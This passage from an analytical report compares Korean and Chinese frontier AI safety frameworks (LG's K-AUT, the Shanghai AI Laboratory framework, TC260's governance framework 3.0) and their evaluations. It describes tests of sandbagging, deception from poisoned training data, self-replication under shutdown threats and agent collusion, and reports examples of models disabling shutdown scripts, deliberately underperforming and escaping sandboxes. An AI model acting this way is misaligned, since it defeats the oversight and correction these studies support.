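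- Social Safety has 75, including disinformation, crime, CBRN weapons and attacks on infrastructure.
- Korean Sensitivity has 60 that stem from the country's history, culture and politics.
- Future Risk has 36, including collusion between AI agents, self-replication and evasion of human oversight.

The Korean domain covers hostility between the Yeongnam and Honam regions, prejudice against North Korean defectors, and the exploitation of exam stress in ways that could lead young people to harm themselves. It also covers denial of the Japanese military's sexual slavery during the Second World War, one-sided belittlement of South Korea's alliance with the United States, and biased statements about politicians. LG bases this domain on the constitution, Korean law and established historical research.

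LG's taxonomy also lists incitement of social unrest, illegal assemblies and obstruction of police officers. A private company in a democracy can therefore treat threats to public order as AI risks, although LG defines illegal assemblies narrowly, as gatherings organised for violence or property destruction.

Some of the 226 items overlap, so they cover fewer than 226 distinct risks. LG lists biased political expression twice, with the same description, and the misuse of brain-computer interfaces under two similar names. Biological weapons have their own entry under Universal Human Values and appear again within CBRN under Social Safety. AI research automation has no entry, though one item covers using AI to accelerate the development of artificial general intelligence without adequate safety measures.

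LG tests its models against the whole list. Each risk has five criteria, and an answer fails if it violates any of them. LG's benchmark, KGC-SAFETY, has 2,260 test items, an average of ten per risk. LG's K-EXAONE model scored 96.1%, compared with 92.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 73.0% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. Although LG calls this independent validation, its model had an obvious advantage, because LG wrote the taxonomy, built the benchmark and trained EXAONE on weaknesses that its testers had found using the same taxonomy.

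Judging answers works well for finding out whether a chatbot will deny a war crime, but poorly for finding out whether a model can copy itself to another computer, because a model might answer a question about replication properly and still be able to do it. LG has published no level of capability at which it would withhold a model, so its hazards are only "watched". Withholding matters particularly for LG because it releases open-weight models. People had downloaded EXAONE models more than 8.8 million times by December 2025.

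LG designed the Korean domain so that developers in other countries could replace it with one covering their own sensitivities and leave the other three domains unchanged, according to LG AI Research's *A New Benchmark for Trust at the India AI Summit*. In effect, LG treats weapons and loss of control as problems for every country and historical disputes as local ones.

| Hazard | NAVER, June 2024 | NAVER, July 2026 | LG's K-AUT, February 2026 |
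|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Has a threshold (loosely defined) | Absent | Watched |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Absent | Absent | Watched |
| Cyber offence | Watched, through one public event | Absent | Watched |
| Autonomous replication | Absent | Absent | Watched |
| AI research automation | Absent | Absent | Watched, in part |
| Loss of control | Watched | Absent | Watched |
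| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Absent | Watched |
| Content and social-stability harms | Watched | Has a threshold for discrimination (loosely defined) | Watched |

### Other Korean developers

KT, a telecommunications company, has also built a safety test around Korean concerns. Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute* describes a set of 14,135 samples that KT and Korea University used to test 12 models that handle both images and text. Dokdo is a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims. The researchers collect sensitive topics from local communities and automatically turn them into questions, images and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They say this would let other countries build similar tests quickly, even without experts on the local culture. Like LG's benchmark, KT's test measures how a model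 responds to sensitive requests and does not set conditions for releasing one.

NAVER was the only Korean company on METR's December 2025 list of companies with frontier safety frameworks, and it qualified with its 2024 framework. Samsung Electronics was not on the list, although it had made the same promise in Seoul as NAVER. Kakao, SK Telecom and Upstage, which are also Korean developers of language models, were not on it either. These companies may well have internal rules or ethics policies.

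## The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as an example for other developers to adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Unlike NAVER and LG, they built their framework around thresholds for dangerous models, which makes it the Chinese document closest in form to those of American companies.

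### Versions and adoption

The framework and the laboratory's tests have separate version numbers. Version 2.0 of the framework had appeared by November 2026, when Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) published a companion to it, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Shanghai AI Lab published test results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported a new round of tests in version 1.5, which has the same title and does not revise the framework itself.

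No developer is known to have adopted the framework for its own models. Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, has come closest. It wrote the companion with Concordia AI, but the companion is guidance for open-weight developers in general, and writing it did not require Z.AI to promise to withhold any of its own models.

A Tsinghua University web page lists the first evaluation, credited to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), with the note "Adopted by international AI safety institutions", but doesn't name any. Even if a safety institute used the tests, that would not commit a company to the thresholds. Concordia AI runs a separate risk monitoring platform and launched version 2.0 in July 2026, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

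### Four kinds of risk

On its web page for the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory divides risks into four groups according to where the threat comes from:

- Misuse risks come from outsiders who deliberately exploit a model's abilities to do harm.
- Loss-of-control risks come from a model's tendency to undermine human control. They include active cases, in which AI systems work against their overseers, and passive cases, in which human oversight gradually shrinks.
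- Accident risks come from human error or a model's misjudgement in safety-critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off many others.
- Systemic risks come from a mismatch between widely used AI and existing social, economic and institutional arrangements.

The laboratory tests seven areas. Cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion are forms of misuse, while strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication belong under loss of control. Collusion between AI agents is the only systemic risk it tests.

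The laboratory does not test any accident risks. If a model that helps run a power grid misread a fault and advised an operator to shut down the wrong line, the damage would depend on the grid's backups and the operator's training as well as on the model. Testing the model alone would therefore reveal little. The same difficulty may explain why the laboratory has not tested passive loss of control or most systemic risks. A model could do well in all seven tested areas and still pose one of these risks.

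### How the two lines work

The framework's red lines are outcomes it defines as unacceptable, and its yellow lines are early warnings. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already presented the yellow line as an addition to company policies such as Anthropic's. The paper's title refers to a line on a graph along which safety improves as fast as capability. Under its proposal, a model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, while a more advanced model needs much more rigorous checks.

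To draw the lines, the laboratory combines three considerations, which it abbreviates as E-T-C:

- Deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people use the model, including the industry, the local rules and the available oversight.
- Threat source (T) is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself.
- Enabling capability (C) is the ability of the model that would make the harm possible.

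Under the Shanghai framework, a change in deployment setting can greatly increase a model's risk even if its capabilities stay the same, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical levels depend mainly on capability. For example, a chatbot that is acceptable behind its developer's filters may not be acceptable once anyone can download it and remove the filters.

Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers of open-weight models should act at lower capability levels than developers who control access to their models. They also add societal resilience as a fourth consideration for judging how likely and severe a harm would be.

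The laboratory places models in three zones. Developers can release a green model routinely and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers should suspend development of a red model, its deployment or both until the risk is low enough.

### Biological weapons from yellow to red

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes one of the framework's red lines for biology as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Evaluators work back from that outcome to situations that could cause it. For example, a person with a little laboratory training and bad intentions (the threat source) might download an open-weight model (the deployment environment) that can diagnose failed experiments (the enabling capability). The yellow line describes a threat scenario of this kind.

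Evaluators then test whether a model has the necessary ability. The framework recommends WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills such as working with laboratory protocols. A model that does badly on both would stay in the green zone. One that does well enough to make the scenario credible would move to yellow, and its developer might let only vetted researchers ask it sensitive biology questions.

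To put the model in the red zone, evaluators would need evidence that the whole scenario could work. They might test whether more novices get past the difficult steps with the model than with only a search engine. Quiz results aren't enough, because a model may know the right answer and still be little help to someone who can't keep a culture alive. The laboratory reports that no model crossed the red line for biology, but its tests could hardly have detected a crossing.

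The wording of the red line is another weakness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises frontier thresholds in general as largely qualitative and gives "meaningful uplift" as an example of a phrase too vague to enforce consistently. The red line's phrase "lowering barriers" is no more precise, since it could also describe the effect of a good textbook.

### The July 2025 evaluation

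The laboratory tested 18 language models that were available by 10 July 2025, 13 of them open-weight. Eight were Chinese (six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek), nine were American, and one came from Mistral AI.

The proprietary models were GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. The evaluation left out stronger models that all three companies already had on the market, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

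The laboratory also measured the models' general abilities. On GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that often require tools, scores ranged from 4.9% for Meta's smallest Llama model to 61.2% for o4-mini. A model that can barely complete an office task is unlikely to carry out a cyberattack alone, so its green rating is not very informative. Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 70% on problems from a difficult mathematics contest but only 8.5% on GAIA, which suggests that a model can reason well and still be bad at acting on its own.

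In its summary, the laboratory rates each test on a six-step scale. Steps 1 and 2 are in the green zone, 3 and 4 are in the yellow zone, and 5 and 6 are in the red zone.

| Area | Test | Step | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Break into a server and find a hidden piece of text | 2 | Green |
| Cyber offence | Go from analysing a security flaw to a working exploit without help | 2 | Green |
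| Biological and chemical risks | Find errors in biological laboratory protocols | 2 | Green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Answer or refuse questions on hazardous biology | 3 | Yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Answer or refuse questions on hazardous chemistry | 3 | Yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change the opinion of a person or another model through dialogue | 3 | Yellow |
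| Strategic deception and scheming | Stay honest under pressure | 2 | Green |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Avoid deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) | 3 | Yellow |
| Uncontrolled autonomous AI research | Avoid pursuing a hidden goal during development | 1 | Green |
| Self-replication | Copy itself to other machines without supervision | 4 | Yellow |
| Collusion | Commit fraud together with other AI agents | None | None |

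The ratings in the table seem to record the worst performers and do not describe a typical model. Self-replication has the highest step, yet most models stayed in the green zone for it and only several reasoning models reached yellow. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research.

For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. It said stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling and a more thorough assessment. Its knowledge tests also measured both what a model knew and how often it refused to answer, so a well-informed model could look safer because it refused.

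Refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues warn that malicious users can remove a model's safety features through further training and then share the altered version. Developers can also damage these features by accident when they train a model on harmless data. The original developer can't fix either problem by withdrawing the model. If one of the 13 open-weight models had been rated red, its developer could have stopped work on the next version, but people would have kept the copies they already had.

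Most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion. The laboratory's definition of this hazard emphasises hidden or unfair influence, often against the interests of the person being persuaded. But the laboratory counts any significant change of opinion as a success in its test, so a chatbot that honestly talks someone out of a false belief could get the same score as one that deceives them. The result is good evidence that the models could influence people in conversation, but weaker evidence that they would manipulate people, and little evidence of how well a propaganda campaign would work.

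The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for uncontrolled AI research by checking whether a model appears to accept its developers' goals while secretly pursuing different ones. OpenAI, Google and Amazon instead assess whether a model could do the work of AI researchers. A model could pass the Shanghai test and still be able to automate a whole laboratory, so the green rating is not evidence that research automation was far away.

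The laboratory didn't assign collusion a zone because it couldn't assess the risk from a single model's abilities. In the test, several agents work together to take money or sensitive information from their targets through tricks such as impersonation. The result depends on the model behind the agents, how they are connected and what they can do to their targets. Newer models had gradually worse safety scores for collusion, persuasion and cyber offence.

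### What changed in version 1.5

For version 1.5, Liu and colleagues tested 13 models that were available by 31 January 2026, none of which was among the original 18. The 13 included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and eight models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. DeepSeek, which had two models in the first evaluation, had none in the second.

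The researchers gave four reasons for the update: more capable models, the spread of autonomous agents, newly recognised kinds of risk, and wider use of open-weight models. They changed the tests in all five areas, so a difference between the two reports could come from the new models, the new tests or both. The overview table in the update shows which tests are new, whereas the first report's table gave zones.

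#### Cyber offence

The laboratory expanded PACEbench, its test of autonomous attacks, to 32 environments, with 17 complex new scenarios. It also tested models on CyBench, a separate set of hacking challenges. The models quickly solved the easy and moderately difficult challenges but consistently failed those that required long-term planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). They often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they couldn't correct their own mistakes.

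The laboratory's result was probably correct for the models it tested, but developers could not have relied on it for long as a guide to frontier models. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in the month version 1.5 came out, and rated Astra Critical less than seven months later.

Liu and colleagues also tried using models for defence. One model attacks a system and another repairs it, over repeated rounds. This method fixed more security flaws.

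#### Persuasion

The new persuasion tests used ten models and measured how far one model could change another's opinion. Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. Persuading a model is cheaper to study than persuading a person, and it also matters if agents negotiate with each other. But a model may accept arguments that a person would reject, or the reverse, so the result doesn't show that people have become easier to manipulate.

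The same problem applies to the proposed remedy. Liu and colleagues used extra training to reduce the models' change of opinion by up to 62.36% without harming their general capabilities. They present this training as a way to make models less vulnerable to persuasion, which might protect an agent from being talked into a bad purchase but would do much less for a voter who reads propaganda.

#### Deception

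In a new experiment on deception, researchers mixed flawed examples into a model's training data. A share of only 1–5% made the model dishonest on other subjects as well. Reducing the share improved honesty slightly. This is one of the report's more practical results, because a company adapting an open-weight model might easily miss a few bad examples among thousands.

#### Uncontrolled AI research

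The laboratory added tests of "misevolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it saves memories and builds its own tools. The agent might remember a shortcut that earned a good rating without doing the job properly, and use it again. Safety reminders in the agent's instructions gave only superficial protection.

The researchers also observed agents running on OpenClaw, a program for autonomous AI agents, as they used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Contact with other agents' posts did not seem to make the observed agents less safe. These tests are more realistic than the original one, but they still don't measure whether a model can do AI research.

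#### Self-replication

In the new scenario, a model has limited resources and faces repeated threats of shutdown. The laboratory wanted to see whether it would copy itself or acquire more resources to survive. This adds a question about motive to the earlier question about ability. But a model in a staged emergency may be acting out the scenario it was given, so its behaviour is uncertain evidence of what it would do in ordinary use.

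Self-replication would also be more dangerous with an open-weight model, which could download its own parameters like anyone else. A proprietary model would first have to obtain them, and its developer presumably guards them. Tse and colleagues nevertheless exclude loss of control from the risks covered in their open-weight companion, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right about the evidence so far, but self-replication seems a likely exception.

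#### Areas without new tests

The laboratory did not re-test collusion or biological and chemical risks in version 1.5, so its last published results on biological weapons are for models from July 2025 or earlier. None of its four reasons for the update explains this choice. The gap in biology is more serious because the laboratory had said in 2025 that the area needed closer study. The newer models were also better at reasoning, which could help a user trying to fix a failed experiment.

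### Sandbagging and the other results

The yellow rating for sandbagging makes the results of all the capability tests less certain, because if a model sometimes does badly on purpose, a low score on a hacking or biology test may not reflect what it can do. If the Shanghai laboratory assumed an upper bound on such a model's abilities, as OpenAI's framework allows, some green ratings might turn yellow.

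The laboratory has an advantage over a company that tests its own products, because it applied the same tests to models from many developers and a red rating would not have stopped it from launching a product. The results are therefore useful for comparing models. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, which also depends on who will have access to it and what safeguards will be in place.

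### Comparison with American lists

In July 2025, the Shanghai framework differed clearly from the leading American ones on persuasion. OpenAI had dropped it as a tracked category three months earlier, and Google did not add harmful manipulation until September. The difference has since narrowed. OpenAI now lists manipulation in its governance framework, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) includes it as one of four main areas. The Shanghai laboratory treats persuasion as a separate area, with its own yellow line and published results, while Meta and Amazon still have no category for it.

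Collusion is still unusual as a separate area. OpenAI researches whether a model might collude with the AI systems that monitor it, but its concern is that the developer could lose control. The Shanghai test covers agents that cooperate to defraud other people. LG also has an item on collusion between agents, so the idea isn't uniquely Chinese.

Nuclear and radiological weapons are missing from both the seven tested areas and the red-line areas that Tse and colleagues list for version 2.0. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), nearly all published company frameworks set triggers for CBRN and cyber offence. However, OpenAI and Meta also have no nuclear threshold, partly because bomb materials are so hard to get. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI may have left these weapons out for the same reason, but they are not known to have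 explained the omission.

Chemical weapons are a borderline case. The laboratory tested chemical knowledge in 2025 and put it in the yellow zone. For version 2.0, Tse and colleagues mention red lines for "biological threats" but not chemical ones. Version 2.0 may have dropped chemical weapons or grouped them with biology, as the first evaluation did.

| Hazard | Status in the Shanghai framework | Latest round of tests |
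|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Has a threshold | July 2025 |
| Chemical weapons | Has a threshold in the 2025 tests; unclear in version 2.0 | July 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Absent | None |
| Cyber offence | Has a threshold | February 2026 |
| Autonomous replication | Has a threshold, within loss of control | February 2026 |
| AI research automation | Has a threshold, within loss of control, but the tests do not measure research ability | February 2026 |
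| Loss of control | Has a threshold | February 2026, for active forms |
| Harmful manipulation | Has a threshold | February 2026 |
| Collusion between AI agents | Watched | July 2025 |
| Accidents in critical infrastructure | Named only | None |
| Content and social-stability harms | Absent | None |

The laboratory lists public health, national security and "societal stability" among the things that frontier risks could threaten, but none of its tested areas concerns illegal speech, political dissent or insults to the state. Political propaganda could count as persuasion, but the test would be whether it changed people's minds, not whether the opinion was forbidden. Other Chinese documents, including the state-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, contain rules about what a model may say.

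## China's state-backed AI Safety Governance Framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers several of the same hazards as the Shanghai framework, but also biased training data, robots that injure people and foreign export controls. The standards committee TC260 released the current version, 3.0, in Chinese and English on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sets out five governance principles, classifies the risks, and then presents technical countermeasures, wider governance measures and guidance for developers, operators and users.

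### Who wrote it and who has to follow it

TC260 drew up the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Research institutes and companies also took part, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0. Some of the companies that future standards will affect therefore had a say in the list.

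The framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster. TC260 published a draft plan for supporting standards only four months after version 1.0, and standards on labelling AI-generated content have since come into effect.

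TC260 set up a separate working group on AI safety in March 2026 and made Zhou Bowen its chair. Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the institute behind China's most threshold-based framework, and now leads the drafting of national AI safety standards. At the group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks. But TC260's six priorities for 2026, as listed by AI Safety in China, include the grading of AI applications, agents and services with human-like personalities, and none is specifically about weapons or cyber offence.

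### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from:

- Inherent risks come from weaknesses in the technology itself, including its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities.
- Application risks arise when people use AI wrongly, carelessly or maliciously.
- Secondary risks are AI's effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics. They include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

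The English edition calls the third class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

The framework can place the same hazard in several classes. It treats a model that deceives its testers as an inherent risk, an agent that decides to attack a computer system as an application risk, and AI that escapes human control as a secondary risk. US frameworks would probably put all three under loss of control or misalignment.

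The list has also become long. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in all of version 2.0. Version 3.0 has 17 entries for inherent risks alone and another 11 for agents, robots and cyberattacks.

### Cyberattacks and disobedient models

Clause 2.2.3 covers cyber offence in three entries. Entry 2.2.3(a) covers attackers who can carry out complex attacks by giving a model instructions in plain language, or who build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. Entry 2.2.3(b) covers the risk that defences relying on fixed rules and known samples will fail, and the risk that uneven progress in AI will upset the balance of power in cyberspace. Entry 2.2.3(c) describes an agent with a legitimate task that breaks the rules, forms an intention to attack and carries out the attack by itself.

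Clause 2.2.3 clearly describes how the harm would happen but includes no measure of a model's ability, so an evaluator using it alone could not tell when a model had become too dangerous to release. OpenAI's Critical threshold at least specifies an ability to look for, which is whether the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

Chinese officials are also worried about American models. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* describes an article in which the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to the computer systems that China's essential services depend on. American developers limit access to such models, but this would do little to reassure a government that expects to be a target.

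TC260 is most specific about models that disobey. Clause 2.1.1(d) describes a model that obtains system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, gets around safeguards, deceives evaluators, hides its real abilities or refuses instructions. A text box gives three examples from industry reports:

- A model that users had told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and went on working.
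- A model that recognised a test deliberately did worse, or concealed what it had done, to get a more favourable result.
- A model that wanted a higher test score broke out of its isolated environment and into real systems outside.

TC260 names no company, but the third example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, raised the same problem on 1 September, when she mentioned frontier models that escaped their sandboxes during safety tests and gained access to outside production systems (Global Times, *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*).

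An engineer could build a test for each of these behaviours, so the clause is more useful than a general warning about rogue AI. The clause largely overlaps with OpenAI's research categories for sandbagging and undermining safeguards. TC260 doesn't say how often or how badly a model would have to misbehave before its developer should withhold it.

The framework discusses AI research automation much more vaguely, in its preface. TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. TC260 only calls for attention and vigilance, without referring to a measurable rate of progress as OpenAI's threshold does.

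The framework also covers autonomous replication. It includes the risk of advanced AI obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power, according to Outlook India.

### Weapons, manipulation and speech

Version 2.0 warned of a loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably involves dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses. TC260 worries that extremists and terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that concern Americans, so it presumably still covers this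 one.

The countermeasure in version 2.0 was to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. This is sensible, but it doesn't solve the retrieval problem, because a model can look up documents that weren't in its training data. TC260 also didn't specify the level of help at which a model would become unacceptable. Its list of weapons differs slightly from the American CBRN list, with missiles instead of radiological devices.

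Other official documents treat these weapons unevenly. A November 2025 government white paper on arms control called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear and biological issues did not mention AI. AI Safety in China suggests that the government may simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemicals China had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In September 2026, Wang Lihong mentioned biology and genetics as fields in which AI makes it easier to violate research ethics, which is a different concern from a novice making a pathogen.

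Clause 2.2.2(c) covers the risk that robots providing companionship or care will manipulate people or make them emotionally dependent. OhmyNews reports that the framework also covers cognitive warfare, the use of information to change how a population thinks. This is closer to the influence operations in OpenAI's governance framework than to emotional dependence on a robot.

TC260 treats speech risks partly as technical faults. Under 2.1.1(c), attackers can trick a model into producing illegal information. Under 2.1.3(a), false or biased training data can distort a model's values and also lead it to produce illegal information. Clause 2.1.2(b) covers discrimination by algorithms, and 2.1.3(f) covers false statements about individuals. None of these clauses defines illegal information, so a developer has to find the definition in Chinese law.

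The table shows how the framework treats each hazard. A countermeasure counts as a threshold only if it is tied to a stated level of capability or risk.

| Hazard | Status | Where it appears | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named only | Version 2.0, on weapons knowledge | Names likely users and one route, but no level of help |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named only, for nuclear weapons | Version 2.0, on weapons knowledge | The same |
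| Cyber offence | Named only | 2.2.3(a) to (c) | Detailed mechanisms, but no measure of ability |
| Autonomous replication | Named only | Outlook India's account of the framework | A brief warning |
| AI research automation | Named only | Preface to version 3.0 | A general warning |
| Loss of control | Named only | 1.5, 2.1.1(d) and 2.2.3(c) | Specific behaviours, but no limit for them |
| Harmful manipulation | Named only | 2.2.2(c), for robots | A brief warning |
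| Content and social-stability harms | Named only | 2.1.1(c), 2.1.2(b), 2.1.3(a) and (f) | Depends on definitions in other rules |

### Entries that American frameworks lack

According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 includes several risks that are missing from American documents. They include illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, cognitive warfare, damage to cultural diversity, and limits that carbon targets place on AI. Another is the "information cocoon", in which a person's own choices and a personalised algorithm together narrow what that person sees. The list also includes an "intelligence gap", presumably between those who have advanced AI and those who don't.

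Some of these risks are less unusual than OhmyNews suggests. OpenAI's governance framework covers influence operations, and NVIDIA lists disinformation and the erosion of democratic values. The EU's code calls for companies to look for risks to society as a whole, which could include information cocoons. Ideological security and cultural diversity are harder to match, since no American developer promises to protect a state's official ideology.

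In clause 2.1.4(c), on supply chains, TC260 writes that certain countries use technological monopolies and unilateral measures such as export controls to maliciously cut off AI supply chains, which could cause shortages of chips, software, tools and services. A Chinese hospital that lost access to updates for its AI system would have a real safety problem. But the clause is at least partly a diplomatic complaint, because TC260 classes the effects of another government's policy as an inherent risk of the technology, alongside hallucination and poisoned data.

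In her September remarks, Wang Lihong went further and accused some countries of publishing misleading test reports to discredit other countries' models, and of using their advantage in training data to promote their own values. She called the general problem "technological hegemony". If Chinese regulators share her view of foreign tests, they may not act on an American finding that a Chinese model is dangerous, even if the finding is correct.

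Appendix 3, which sets out principles for trustworthy AI, also reflects international politics. OhmyNews reports that it includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

A large part of version 3.0 concerns models that escape their operators, so OhmyNews oversimplifies when it concludes that Americans fear technology escaping human beings, while China fears technology escaping the order of state and society. The contrast would also be smaller if China's framework were compared with the EU's code instead of American company frameworks.

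### How the list grew

TC260 has released each version during China's annual cybersecurity week in September. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. They also let TC260 respond to new technology much faster than a legislature could.

#### Version 1.0, September 2024

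TC260 wrote the first version to implement the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote international consensus, according to its introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). SESEC is a European project that tracks Chinese standards. Version 1.0 covered only two classes of risk, inherent and application. A summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, *ai safety governance framework*, divides the application risks into network, real-world, cognitive and ethical domains.

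Version 1.0 already listed many of the risks that now attract attention, including information cocoons, cognitive warfare and supply chain disruption. It also warned briefly that AI might help non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction and might one day escape human control.

#### Version 2.0, September 2025

The second version added the class of secondary risks and discussed the most severe hazards at greater length. China Daily (2025) describes a new principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" because the aim was now to keep the technology under human control as well as to prevent particular risks. A new appendix said humans should keep the final decision, and TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch would be useful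 only if the model had not learned to disable it, as happens in the first example in version 3.0's text box.

Version 2.0 also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 warned that flaws in a base model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. Its only countermeasure was to better assess how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. That measure would not address criminals who deliberately remove a model's safeguards.

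TC260 returns to this problem in clause 2.1.1(b) of version 3.0, where it acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. Chinese companies release many open-weight models, so TC260 has a reason to be even-handed, but its criticism of closed models is fair.

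Version 1.0 mentioned employment only in a vague remark about changing traditional views. In version 2.0, TC260 stated that AI reduces the value of labour and will significantly reduce demand for traditional work. It also warned that people who rely on AI could lose the ability to study, research and create independently. OpenAI's criteria would probably exclude these harms because they are gradual.

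#### Version 3.0, September 2026

The third version gives agents and embodied AI (systems that act through a physical body, such as robots) their own clauses. Wen Yuheng explains the change by saying that software used to copy the real world into cyberspace, whereas agents' actions in cyberspace now affect the real world.

Clause 2.2.1 lists four kinds of agent risk. An agent may have excessive permissions, misunderstand its goal, use a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or store false or private information in its memory. Clause 2.2.2 similarly divides the risks of robots into those involving their sensors, their movements, their relations with people and their work in groups. In a warehouse, for example, one faulty robot could cause a chain of accidents among the others.

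Appendix 2 adds a framework for managing agents. OhmyNews compares the framework to a personnel department. Each agent gets a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its high-risk actions, and the operator withdraws its credentials when the agent is no longer in use. These rules could also limit some of the damage from a disobedient model, though TC260 has no test for when one becomes disobedient.

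### How TC260 grades a risk

TC260 introduced a system for grading risks in version 2.0, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* calls one of the two most significant changes. The grading principles are in Appendix 1. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 has five levels. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on a state broadcaster's website, emphasizes matching safety measures to the level of risk.

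The grade depends on the setting in which people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how many people or organisations use it. If a small company uses a chatbot to summarise its meetings, the grade should be low because the setting is harmless, the system does little on its own, and few people depend on it. The grade would rise if a national rail operator gave the same model control over its signals, because the setting and the scale would have changed.

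Unlike the Shanghai framework, TC260's framework does not consider the source of the threat or the particular ability that makes a model dangerous. Its approach suits accidents and failures in ordinary use, which are worse when many people rely on a system, but it suits weapons less well. A terrorist who consults a model about a pathogen is one user in no recognised setting, so two of the three factors, setting and scale of use, could be low while the danger was extreme. A regulator could compensate by giving great weight to the third factor, intelligence, but a general measure of intelligence would not show whether the model is good at biology.

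The grading system's effect depends largely on how regulators apply it. Sheehan and Singer describe the system in version 2.0 as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects regulators to adapt it to their own sectors. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. The levels apply to whole AI systems in use, so they don't set separate thresholds for cyber offence or biological weapons.

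### Where the rules on content are binding

Much of the framework is not legally binding on companies, but China's content rules are. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for the country's binding AI regulations to date, with privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary concerns.

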